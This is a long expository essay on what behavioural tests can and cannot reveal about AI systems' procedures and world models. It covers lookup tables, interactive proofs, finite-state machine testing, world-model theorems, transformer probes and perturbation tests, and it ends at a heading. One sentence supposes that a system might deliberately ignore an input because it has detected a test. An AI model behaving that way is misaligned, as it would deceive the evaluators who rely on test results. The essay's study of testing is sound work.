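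It also allows behaviour to count as evidence. Block describes a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves to the other board. The trick fools people because strong chess is normally a sign of ability. James Moor had argued in 1976 that passing a Turing test should likewise count as evidence that further facts could overturn. The philosopher Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure. His reply is close to Garrido-Merchán and Blanco's economy argument and has the same gap, since following a procedure might be how the machine understands.

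### Why nobody could build the table

Block estimated the size of his own list. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this doesn't matter, because a single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is correct, but a tester usually has a different concern. She wants to know how an actual solver works, and she can ignore a rival that nobody could build.

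The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes the point with arithmetic, where it is easier to see what the rule book would have to contain. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and after the twentieth number reaches an entry that gives the sum. He is only looking up answers. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. (The usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer 10⁸⁰, which makes matters worse for Book A.)

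An abridged table would not help. Levesque takes 10²⁰ entries as roughly the limit of what people could build in 2009, and a table of that size would contain the answer to a randomly chosen list with probability 10⁻¹⁸⁰. But it could hold the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The task with two handwritten digits has only 100 possible pairs, so its table would fit on one page. A test can rule out tables only if it draws on more possible questions than the solver could store answers to.

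### From a passed test to a capacity

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, makes a more careful argument from size. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but excludes it by adding to Block's definition the condition that the system must produce its replies without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already considered a similar amendment and thought that adopting it would concede his point, because it refers to what goes on inside the system. Shieber agrees that the condition is about the inside, but argues that a behavioural test can establish that a system meets it.

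His model is the interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which one party asks another random questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. Suppose someone claims he can tell two enormous networks of dots and lines apart. The questioner secretly picks one, rearranges its dots, and asks which it was. The claimant can answer correctly every time if the networks differ in structure, but if they have the same structure he can only guess, and his chance of passing k rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ.

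The same reasoning applies to sums. A tester draws twenty of Levesque's lists at random after the solver's design is fixed, and the solver answers every one correctly. A solver that could handle fewer than half of all lists would do this less than once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts, so the tester can be confident that this one handles at least half. That is at least 5 × 10¹⁹⁹ lists, and no physical device could store that many answers, so twenty correct answers are enough to reject the table. Levesque reports that Shieber's estimates of how much information matter can hold, made on very weak assumptions, fall well short of what Book A needs.

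If the question is only whether the sum is odd, guessing gets half the answers right, so the tester has to set a higher accuracy threshold. To show with similar confidence that a solver is right more than 90% of the time, she still needs only a short test of 132 questions, all answered correctly, since 0.9¹³² is a little under one in a million.

The argument requires the tester to draw questions at random from the whole range she cares about. This is easy for lists of numbers, but there is no agreed list of possible remarks in a conversation, or agreement on how often each should come up. Shieber offers the interactive proof as an analogy for the Turing test, not a formal model of it. He claims only to have answered Block's argument against the test, so another might still succeed.

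### Small procedures without the meaning

After ruling out the table, Levesque gives the person in the room a second book. Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table for adding single digits and instructions to work through the columns from right to left, write down the last digit of each total and carry the rest. Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B really learns to add. He also argues that any procedure small enough to exist would have to take the numbers apart and combine partial results, and that we would call any such procedure addition, however odd it looked.

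This is persuasive for sums. But Levesque adds that the man with Book B may never have heard of addition. The book could use unfamiliar symbols instead of digits, and he would follow it just as well without connecting what he did to numbers or counting. He would have a functional understanding of sums, and he would have states that track digits and carries. The symbol-grounding problem would remain, however, and Searle could repeat that the man has only symbols.

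The gap widens if the people outside the room ask only whether the sum of the twenty numbers is odd. A table is still impossible, because there are 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, but the parity solver needs only one bit of memory, to track whether the count of odd numbers is odd or even. A solver that works out the sum needs more memory, so if the tester kept tightening the size limit, she would exclude it first. Size limits work against memorised answers, but they can favour a shortcut that ignores most of what the task is about.

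Levesque extends his conclusion from sums to Chinese by arguing that an unrestricted conversation is far more complex than a sum, and so even harder to fake. That seems right if faking means looking up answers. It is less clear that complexity rules out every compact procedure for conversing in Chinese without understanding it. His argument about addition depended on knowing what an addition procedure must look like, and nobody has a comparable account of Chinese conversation.

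Block also imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation doesn't require a larger machine. He thought it arguably unintelligent, since it would be calculating trajectories rather than doing philosophy, but admitted that he had not given the full argument. According to Shieber, Block later said that the claim went too far. The example is also much weaker than the lookup table, because many people who deny that a lookup table thinks would hesitate to say the same of a complete simulation of a thinking person.

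### Machines that behave until the test is over

Shieber's argument shows that a solver answers most questions correctly. Engineers who test circuits and communication protocols often need to know that a device responds correctly to every input, and their theory of testing begins with a negative result.

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and input together determine its output and next state. Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify such a machine among all finite-state machines, because some machine that behaves differently outside the experiment would have produced the same record.

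A parity machine reads a stream of 0s and 1s and reports after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs two states. If a tester feeds a million bits into a black box and every report is correct, the box might be a parity machine, or it might be one that also counts its inputs and always reports "odd" after the millionth. No choice of inputs would help her, because the two machines give the same reports for any first million bits. If she continued to two million, she still couldn't rule out a machine that counts further before switching to "odd".

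But each of these impostors needs memory to keep its count. The one that waits for a million inputs has about two million states, so a tester who knows that the box has at most 22 states can rule it out.

### The price of a complete test

If two finite-state machines with a and b states behave differently, some string of at most a + b − 1 inputs makes them produce different outputs. A tester who can return the black box to its starting state therefore needs to try only finitely many strings. If the box passes, it matches the intended machine on every string, however long.

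M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 showed how to do this with far fewer tests than brute force would take. The tester has a reference machine with n states, none of them redundant, which does the task correctly. There are p possible inputs, and the black box has at most e states more than the reference. Each test starts from a reset and consists of three stretches of input:

1. a string that brings the reference machine to one of its n states;
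2. any string of up to e + 1 further inputs;
3. a string chosen to tell the reference machine's states apart by their outputs, which checks that the black box has ended up where it should.

The tester goes through every combination. There are n states to start from, up to n − 1 closing strings and p^(e+1) middle strings of full length, so the number of tests grows roughly as

n² × p^(e+1).

For the parity machine with twenty extra states allowed, n = 2, p = 2 and e = 20, so the formula gives 2² × 2²¹ = 8,388,608. Working through this case by hand confirms the scale. Each test consists of an opening string that is empty or a single 1, any middle string of up to 21 bits, and a closing 0, which leaves the count unchanged and prompts a report. Many of these tests are the opening parts of longer ones. Dropping those leaves 3,145,728 tests with about 71 million bits in total, which a computer could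 run quickly.

The method saves many more tests when the reference machine is larger. With 100 states and the same allowance of twenty extra states, brute force over all strings of the necessary length would take about 8 × 10⁶⁵ tests, while the formula gives 21 billion.

No method can avoid the exponential growth in e, because the twenty extra states could act as a combination lock. The machine starts in the first of them and moves one step along each time the input matches the next bit of a secret string, reporting parity correctly as it goes. On any mismatch it switches permanently to an ordinary two-state parity machine. It gives a wrong report only if all twenty bits match. There are 2²⁰ possible strings, and each test after a reset can try only one, so a complete test needs at least 1,048,576 trials. The three million above are within a factor of three of that minimum.

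Each further state doubles the minimum number of tests. With 100 extra states, testing would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second. A solver needs only ten bits of memory to have 1,024 states, and certifying that a black box of that size computes parity would take more than 10³⁰⁷ tests.

This is why Shieber's test can be so short. It allows a few errors, and the combination lock shows how much a tester can miss as a result. If a tester tries twenty random strings of at least twenty bits on a lock with a twenty-bit secret, the machine has a 99.998% chance of passing.

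### Two machines for one function

Suppose the tester runs all 3,145,728 tests and the black box passes every one. She now knows its function, meaning the output it gives for every possible input, but not its procedure. The box may have two states, one for odd and one for even. Or it may have ten, which it uses to track the last decimal digit of the number of 1s and report whether that digit is odd. Both machines are within the limit of 22 states, and they give the same output for every stream of bits, however long.

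She does learn something about the machine's internal states. A machine that is in the same state after two different histories has to respond identically to the same inputs from then on. Since the correct report on the next 0 depends on whether the count so far is odd, any machine that passes must be in different states after odd and even counts. A complete test therefore establishes the minimum distinctions a solver has to make, but not what else it keeps track of, as the ten-state machine shows.

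A complete record of the machine's behaviour also leaves open what its states represent. The two-state machine would work equally well for tracking whether a light is on, if each 1 stood for a press of the switch. The same record would fit either reading, though a tester who uses the machine for sums might say that its states represent oddness.

### Whether the remaining difference matters

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that nothing important remains once the behaviour is settled. Michael Dummett held that a robot that behaved like a speaker in all essential ways would have as good a claim as a human to implicit knowledge of the language, however different its mechanism. Shieber explains the appeal of this view by comparing intelligence to fluency in Italian. It makes sense to say that a boy with a cough is faking a cold, because a cold has a hidden cause, but it would be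 silly to say that someone who has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian is only faking fluency. Levesque likewise concludes that behaviour is the real issue and that the scientific problem is how to produce it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Alan Turing, moralist*, finds in Turing's proposal the ethical principle that we should judge others by relevant behaviour we can observe, not by inner essences we cannot presume to know.

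Konigsberg (2026) defends the opposite view in *Beyond Behavior*. He argues that saying a system reasons or understands is a claim about its process, and that correct outputs from an unknown process cannot support that claim. He rejects Turing's reply that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. When a person says she is in pain, he argues, we also know that she has a nervous system, a childhood in which she learned what the word means, and a body that can be injured. We lack that independent support with a machine. He compares AI evaluation today to psychology before the late 1950s, when behaviourists excluded inner processes from scientific study and so could not explain much of what they most needed to explain.

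Which view is right depends on what is meant by understanding. If the complete test covers the specified range of questions, the two-state and ten-state machines have exactly the same functional understanding. They differ in representational understanding, because only the ten-state machine has states for the last digit of the count. Whether either has strong understanding still depends on one's philosophy of mind.

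Dummett's view is also easiest to accept when two procedures give the same answer to every possible question, but testing every question is impractical for all but the smallest machines. For larger machines, testers can establish only that the procedures agree on the questions they asked. The procedures may give different answers to other questions, so even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to care which one a solver uses. Even after a complete test, a change of purpose can reveal the difference, as when the driving network is moved to an ambulance.

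## When does good performance show that a solver has a model of its world?

A tester who assumes almost nothing about a black box except a limit on its size needs an impractical number of tests to certify it. If she can instead assume that it does well at a wide range of tasks, she needs far fewer tests to learn something about what it contains.

A tester would hope to find a world model, an account of how the environment changes that is good enough to predict the results of actions. The model might be an explicit simulator inside the solver, or it might be recoverable only from the solver's choices. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term remains loosely defined, and that one can view even a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a world model.

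The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model and an agent can simply keep looking at it. The strongest opposing result is from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), who prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a varied enough set of long tasks, a tester can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

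### What counts as a general agent

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and from any state it can eventually reach any other. A world model here is an estimate of P for every combination of s, a and s′, with a known limit on the error.

A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order. Each sub-goal specifies some acceptable states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also join two or more series with "or". A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

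The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance, where d is the agent's failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the agent works or was trained, except that it does not choose its actions at random.

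### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose the agent is in a room with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. The tester, who does not know this figure, gives the agent an either-or goal: press a red button and then get at most r openings in 25 pushes, or press a blue button and then get more than r openings in 25 pushes.

The agent's only real decision is which button to press, because afterwards it can only keep pushing the door. A good agent presses the button that matches the more likely result, so it should press blue if r is 3 and red if r is 15. For this door, the chance of at most 6 openings is 0.34 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.51, so a perfect agent switches from blue to red at r = 7. It would switch at the same point for any door that opens on between about 26% and 30% of pushes. The tester has therefore found P to within a few percentage points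 from the button presses alone, without anyone touching the door.

The reading is slightly less precise for an imperfect agent. With d = 0.1, the agent may press the wrong button if that button's chance of success is at least 90% of the other's. At r = 7 the chances are 0.49 and 0.51, so it may press either button and may switch at 7 or 8. At r = 6 and r = 8 the chances differ too much for it to choose wrongly.

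Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is never more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the limit is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.033 at a depth of 501. Each push uses two sub-goals, one for making it and one for its result, and the button uses another, so a depth of 51 allows 25 pushes. With d = 0, the limit would be exactly 0.1, which is also the standard error from watching 25 tosses of a fair coin. In this sense, a perfect agent's choices are at least as informative as watching the event itself.

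An agent that often fails can still reveal P accurately if its goals are deep enough. If it reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate (d = 0.9) on goals of depth 501, its behaviour reveals P = 0.5 to within 0.1. Rare events are harder to estimate accurately. When P is 0.01 and d is 0.1, the limit on the error at depth 501 is 0.0066, or two-thirds of P, so a capable agent may be badly wrong about how often a rare event happens.

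### Agents that look one step ahead

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider agents that are perfect at immediate goals, which must be met right after the first action, but may be poor at longer-term ones. They prove that no method can recover any transition probability from such an agent, even roughly.

An agent with an immediate goal only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose the goal is for the door to be open at the next step, and the agent can push or pull. If it pushes, the tester learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but either probability, taken alone, could still be anything from 0 to 1. The long either-or goals reveal more because they make the agent compare a probability with a threshold the tester has set.

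### Agents that break the assumptions

Real agents tend to do very well at some goals and very badly at others. An agent that always fails at even one achievable goal has d = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Richens and colleagues therefore tried a simplified version of their method on such agents, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, which were longer for some agents than for others.

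Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its conditions. Good average performance was enough here, although the environment had only 20 states and was much simpler than a city or a conversation.

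*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices. The two buttons' chances of success add up to 1, so an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. That is at least half of the best possible rate, but its choices carry no information about the door. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and its error limits are looser. In the example with P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the limits are about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

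Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that do not randomise, much simpler goals are enough. "At most 7 openings in 25 pushes" covers 726,206 orders of results, and the original theorem treats each one as a separate series. Each simpler goal joins only two series, such as "press red and the next push opens the door" and "press blue and the next s pushes all leave it shut". For the sticky door, the red series has a chance of 0.3, and the blue series has a chance of 0.34 when s is 3 and 0.24 when s is 4. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when s is 3 and red when s is 4. Those two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error also shrinks faster than in the original theorem as the runs get longer.

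The last extension covers agents that cannot fully see which state they are in. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. It can even achieve a goal without realising it. The agent needs skill only for its first choice, where it has to favour the likelier result. The theorem fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true states, and Cifuentes suspects that adding a time penalty could also make it fail.

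### Recoverable information and working models

A table of stored answers could pass the test with the buttons. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 useful values of r for each, the tester can set at most 50,000 either-or goals from a given starting state. A programmer who knew the environment could store the right button for every goal, along with directions for getting from any state to any other. This solver would meet the theorem's conditions on all the goals the tester uses, and the tester could work out the probabilities from the points where its answers switch. But the solver would never use the probabilities for anything else, and it would have no answer for a different kind of goal.

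Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they make no claim that the agent plans with it or about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. In the terms used here, the theorem shows that a solver with functional understanding over a range of goals carries certain information. Representational understanding would also require internal states that stand for the probabilities and guide the solver's choices. A tester can rule out a lookup table, as she could with Levesque's sums, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth for any table to cover.

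Even this limited conclusion is stronger than some better-known ones. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that those beliefs need not be true, and that one can fit such beliefs even to purely random behaviour. Under the good regulator theorem of 1970, even a policy that takes the same action in every state counts as a model, though many cite the theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. The new theorem recovers the actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

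That assumption is also hard to check. To confirm that an agent's failure rate is low, the tester has to know how well the best possible agent would do, which generally requires knowing the probabilities already. If she knows them, she can compare the recovered values with the true ones directly. Otherwise, she has to infer the agent's competence from the goals she has seen it attempt.

### A street map with impossible streets

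Researchers looking for world models in language models and similar systems usually set a less demanding test than long either-or goals. They train a network on sequences of moves, such as those in a board game, and check whether the next move it predicts is legal.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a solver that performs well without a model of its world. In the paper's version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. The solver picks a column at random, so its move is legal unless that column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, more than 99% of all possible positions have no full column, so the solver looks almost perfect even though it has no information about the board.

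Consider the smallest finite-state machine that accepts exactly the legal sequences of moves. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. But that continuation may be long. If every column on two different boards has at least 500 free places, every series of 500 moves is legal on both, so the legality check, which looks only one move ahead, cannot show whether a solver distinguishes them.

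Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea, using the shortest continuations that separate two states. They call the set of these continuations the boundary.

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. A solver with the right world model allows exactly the same continuations after both, and the score is the share of pairs for which it does.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the solver also treats as legal after the first history only. Precision is the share of the solver's own boundary that really does separate the two states. The random Connect-4 solver has a recall of zero.

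Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on New York taxi rides and then applied the tests to them. Each ride was a list of turns through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street in their data. The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two points, but they did much worse on the new tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's predictions and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

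Too little training may explain some of this. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the same random traversals of Manhattan but trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because the networks were still improving after the first. They compared ordinary training with two existing methods that predict several turns ahead (MTP and JTP) and with their own method, NextLat. NextLat also trains a network to predict its own next internal state, which encourages it to compress the history into a summary of where it is. For the detour test, they replaced three-quarters of a network's chosen turns with random legal ones.

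| Training method | Legal next turn | Valid routes | Compression score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| MTP | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

All four networks get the same perfect score on the legality check, though they clearly differ. NextLat's reconstructed map has only scattered, mostly local errors, but it still doesn't match Manhattan. The results also raise a doubt about the compression score, because JTP scores half as much as ordinary training yet handles detours slightly better. If a solver's predictions depend on how it reached an intersection, its model of the city is inconsistent, but apparently it need not navigate any worse.

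### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing what held it in its orbit. Isaac Newton's laws explained Kepler's elliptical orbits and also gave quantities that Kepler's geometry could not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions learns anything like Newton's laws.

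The inductive bias probe examines how a trained network learns something new. Many rules fit a small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these rules over others. The tester creates many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state of the world, trains a copy of the network briefly on each, and checks its answers to new inputs. If the network works with those states, it should give the same answer to inputs that correspond to the same state, and often different answers to inputs that correspond to different states.

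A tester could expose the parity solver by assigning an arbitrary label to each handwritten digit and retraining the solver on a few examples. The solver would always give a 2 and an 8 the same label. The tester would still judge the solver only by its outputs, although the retraining means the test is not purely behavioural.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation its predictions account for) above 0.9999. When they adapted it to 100 small tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones. They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions.

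Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

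The comparison is not quite fair. The force depends on the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly, but the orbits gave the network very little information about it. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The missing information about mass cannot be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas omit the distance, which the network could work out from the positions in its input.

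Results from the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn the part of the state that their training task requires, much as the parity solver keeps one bit per digit. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on game records and then adapted it to draw the board. The board it drew was often wrong, but the legal moves on it frequently matched those on the true board. Networks of every type they tried tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

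A low score on the probe does not prove that the information is missing, because a network might hold it in a form that brief retraining does not pick up. Still, the Othello networks that scored higher on the probe also learned new tasks better, such as judging which player had more pieces on the board.

### Searching for an illegal move

In the Myhill–Nerode tests, a network counts as allowing a move if it gives the move at least a certain probability, which the tester must choose. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that any such cut-off is ad hoc. They use a simpler test, in which a network is sound if its first choice is legal after every legal sequence of chess moves. Soundness resembles Kleinberg and Mullainathan's goal of producing valid output without identifying the rule.

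Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks on six collections of games, some random and some played by people or chess programs. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. They then had each network play 1,000 games as Black against an adversary, starting after ten moves taken from the network's training games. The adversary chose the legal move that made the network assign the highest probability to an illegal reply.

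None of the 24 networks was sound. One of them, trained in the ordinary way on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this adversary, but in only 17% when White played the legal moves that the network rated most likely. An adversary that played the moves the network rated least likely, an idea taken from the taxi detours, was generally no more effective than one that moved at random.

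A network trained on 16 million games between people seemed much more robust, and the strongest adversary beat it in only about 39% of games. But when the games began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, the figure rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed sound because it had learned to play good moves, which kept the games close to those it had trained on. Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable after about 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, even though the rules of chess stay the same throughout a game.

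A single illegal move proves that a network is unsound, but not that it has no model of the board. The network receives only the list of moves so far, and people who play chess blindfold lose track of pieces too. The sudden failure after 150 moves is stronger evidence against such a model, because a solver that tracked the board and chose its moves from that position alone should not fail at a particular length.

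### Why good routes were not enough

Checking the next move and setting immediate goals both test only one step ahead, so a solver can get a perfect score on either while ignoring whatever affects only later steps. But a perfect score on immediate goals does not determine any transition probability, whereas Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole finite-state machine if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence. This is because any difference between two states eventually affects which next moves are legal. The taxi and chess networks did not meet this condition. They were only nearly perfect, and only on typical sequences, and a solver can do that well while confusing a great many states.

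The taxi networks still look like a counterexample to the first theorem, since they planned whole routes, which are long goals. In Manhattan a given turn always leads to the same place, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the theorem's error limit is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions would therefore reveal the street map exactly.

The taxi networks did not meet those conditions. Their goals were long but all of one kind, reaching a given destination, and they met them reliably only when the journey so far resembled those in their training data. Many false maps are good enough for that. A driver can be wrong about a street that none of her routes use without ever taking a wrong turn on them. Her mistake can show only if roadworks send her down that street or someone asks whether it would be a quicker way home.

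## How can a test separate two solvers that score alike?

A solver's shortcut, like a driver's false map, shows only where it and the intended procedure give different answers. A result shifts the odds between two hypotheses about a solver according to how probable each hypothesis made that result:

odds after = odds before × P(result | first hypothesis) / P(result | second hypothesis).

If both hypotheses predict the same answer to a question, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however difficult the question is and however often the tester asks it. She needs questions on which the hypotheses predict different answers. If ordinary cases include none, she has to create them by changing something.

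### Moving the pill

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents that had to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor. In the first test, the pill was always on one side when the floor was grass and on the other when it was sand, and both agents found it about 99% of the time. The researchers then placed the pill without regard to the floor. One agent still found it more than 99% of the time, but the other's success rate fell to about half because it had been choosing its turn by the floor. The agent that failed had trained only in mazes with the original pairing, while the other had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill side.

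Moving the pill showed that the second agent was not following it, but did not show what the agent was following. To find that out, the researchers had to suspect that the floor was the cue and change it separately. Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying the real cue can be much harder than discovering that there is one.

Another of their experiments tests whether an agent has an internal memory. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, and the agent can see only one tile around itself. An agent with no internal memory solved this almost perfectly by moving to one wall as soon as it saw the tile and following that wall to the end, so its position determined which way it turned. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along, it reached the correct end in at most 11% of runs. An agent with internal memory still succeeded more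 than 99% of the time.

In a third case, two agents step left or right at the same time. One chooses at random and the other copies it about nine times in ten. Watching them can't show which one leads, so the odds stay even. Suppose the tester then forces the red agent to go left, and the blue one goes right. Blue would do that half the time if it were the leader and about a tenth of the time if it were the imitator, so the odds that blue leads are now about five to one.

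The position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* argues that AI agents in general should be studied this way, using perturbations and specially built environments, because scores alone don't explain the behaviour behind them.

### One equation for each change

The maze had two candidate cues. When there are more inputs, the tester needs to know how many changes are enough. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact answer for one family of solvers.

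Their example is a video of a droplet falling past a printed ruler. The solver has to report the droplet's speed. The correct answer is m × c × f, where m is how many pixels the droplet moves per frame, c is the millimetres per pixel according to the ruler, and f is the frames per second stated in the question.

Suppose that a solver's report is a product of powers of these inputs,

report = k × mᵖ × c^q × fʳ,

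where k is a constant. An exponent of 0 means that the solver ignores the input. A solver that measures correctly has p = q = r = 1, and one that always reports the same speed has p = q = r = 0.

The tester multiplies the inputs by known factors A, B and C and compares the new report with the old one. Taking logarithms of the ratio gives

log(new/old) = p log A + q log B + r log C.

Each change therefore supplies one linear equation in the three unknown exponents. Three unknowns need three equations, none of which follows from the others, and n inputs need n such changes. With fewer, a whole line or plane of different solvers fits the record equally well. (The mathematical name for this is a rank condition: the matrix whose rows are the logarithms of the factors must have rank n.)

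Making a change bigger may make a weak response easier to detect through noise, but it gives no information about p or r. Doubling the ruler's scale gives log(new/old) = q log 2, and multiplying it by eight gives log(new/old) = q log 8, which is the same equation multiplied by three.

A tester interested in only one input sometimes needs fewer changes, but they must combine into a change to that input alone. Relabelling the ruler already changes only one input, so it is enough to find q, but she learns nothing from it about the rest of the solver.

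### Three changes to a falling droplet

Khanbayov and colleagues make three changes. They relabel the ruler, so that the same marks stand for a different length. They enlarge the whole picture, ruler included, so that the droplet crosses more pixels but each pixel stands for a proportionally shorter distance. They also state a different frame rate. The table, calculated from the formula, shows how doubling the ruler's labelled length, the picture's size or the stated frame rate affects the speeds that five solvers output.

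| Solver | Ruler's scale doubled | Picture doubled in size | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Ignores the motion | × 2 | × ½ | × 2 |
| Always reports the same speed | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

Relabelling the ruler cannot distinguish a solver that ignores only the ruler from one that ignores everything. Rescaling the picture can, but it cannot distinguish a perfect measurer from the solver that ignores everything, since neither should change its answer. Changing the frame rate cannot distinguish a perfect measurer from solvers that ignore the ruler or the motion.

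All three changes are needed to give every solver its own row. Changing only the ruler and the picture leaves the perfect measurer tied with the solver that ignores the frame rate. Changing only the ruler and the frame rate leaves the perfect measurer tied with the solver that ignores the motion. Changing only the picture and the frame rate leaves the solver that ignores the frame rate tied with the constant solver.

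The table is also only useful if the responses it lists as correct really are correct. An earlier version of the protocol wrongly listed half the speed as the correct response to a doubled frame rate. More frames per second means less time between frames, so the speed doubles, and the mistake would have caused a correct response to be marked wrong. The table also can't show why a solver ignores an input. A system that ignores the ruler on purpose, perhaps because it has detected a test, produces the same row of results as one that never learned to read it.

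### The score for not looking

Khanbayov and colleagues also had models report the spacing of the ruler's marks. The spacing stated for the ruler was the true value in a third of the questions, half of it in another third and twice it in the rest. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10%.

The blind baseline, meaning the best expected score for a solver that ignores the input under test, is 1/3 when that input is the ruler. If the true spacing is d, the acceptable answers run from 0.45d to 0.55d in one condition, from 0.9d to 1.1d in another and from 1.8d to 2.2d in the third. These ranges do not overlap, so any given answer is correct in at most one condition. Since the solver's answer cannot depend on the condition, its expected score is at most 1/3. Answering at random doesn't raise this limit, because it only averages the scores of the individual answers. A solver that always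 answers d reaches the limit.

When the conditions have unequal shares, the baseline is the share of the most common one. The solver that always says two digits don't add up to more than nine is a blind solver, and its 55% is the baseline for that question. If the ranges overlap, the baseline rises because one answer can be right in two conditions. The baseline doesn't hold if something else in the question, such as its wording, gives the condition away.

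A model has to beat the baseline by a fair margin before a test can show that it read anything. With 243 answers, it must be right at least 41% of the time for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that it read something. This threshold rises to roughly 47–51% if the model's answers about the same clip tend to be right or wrong together.

### Three models below the baseline

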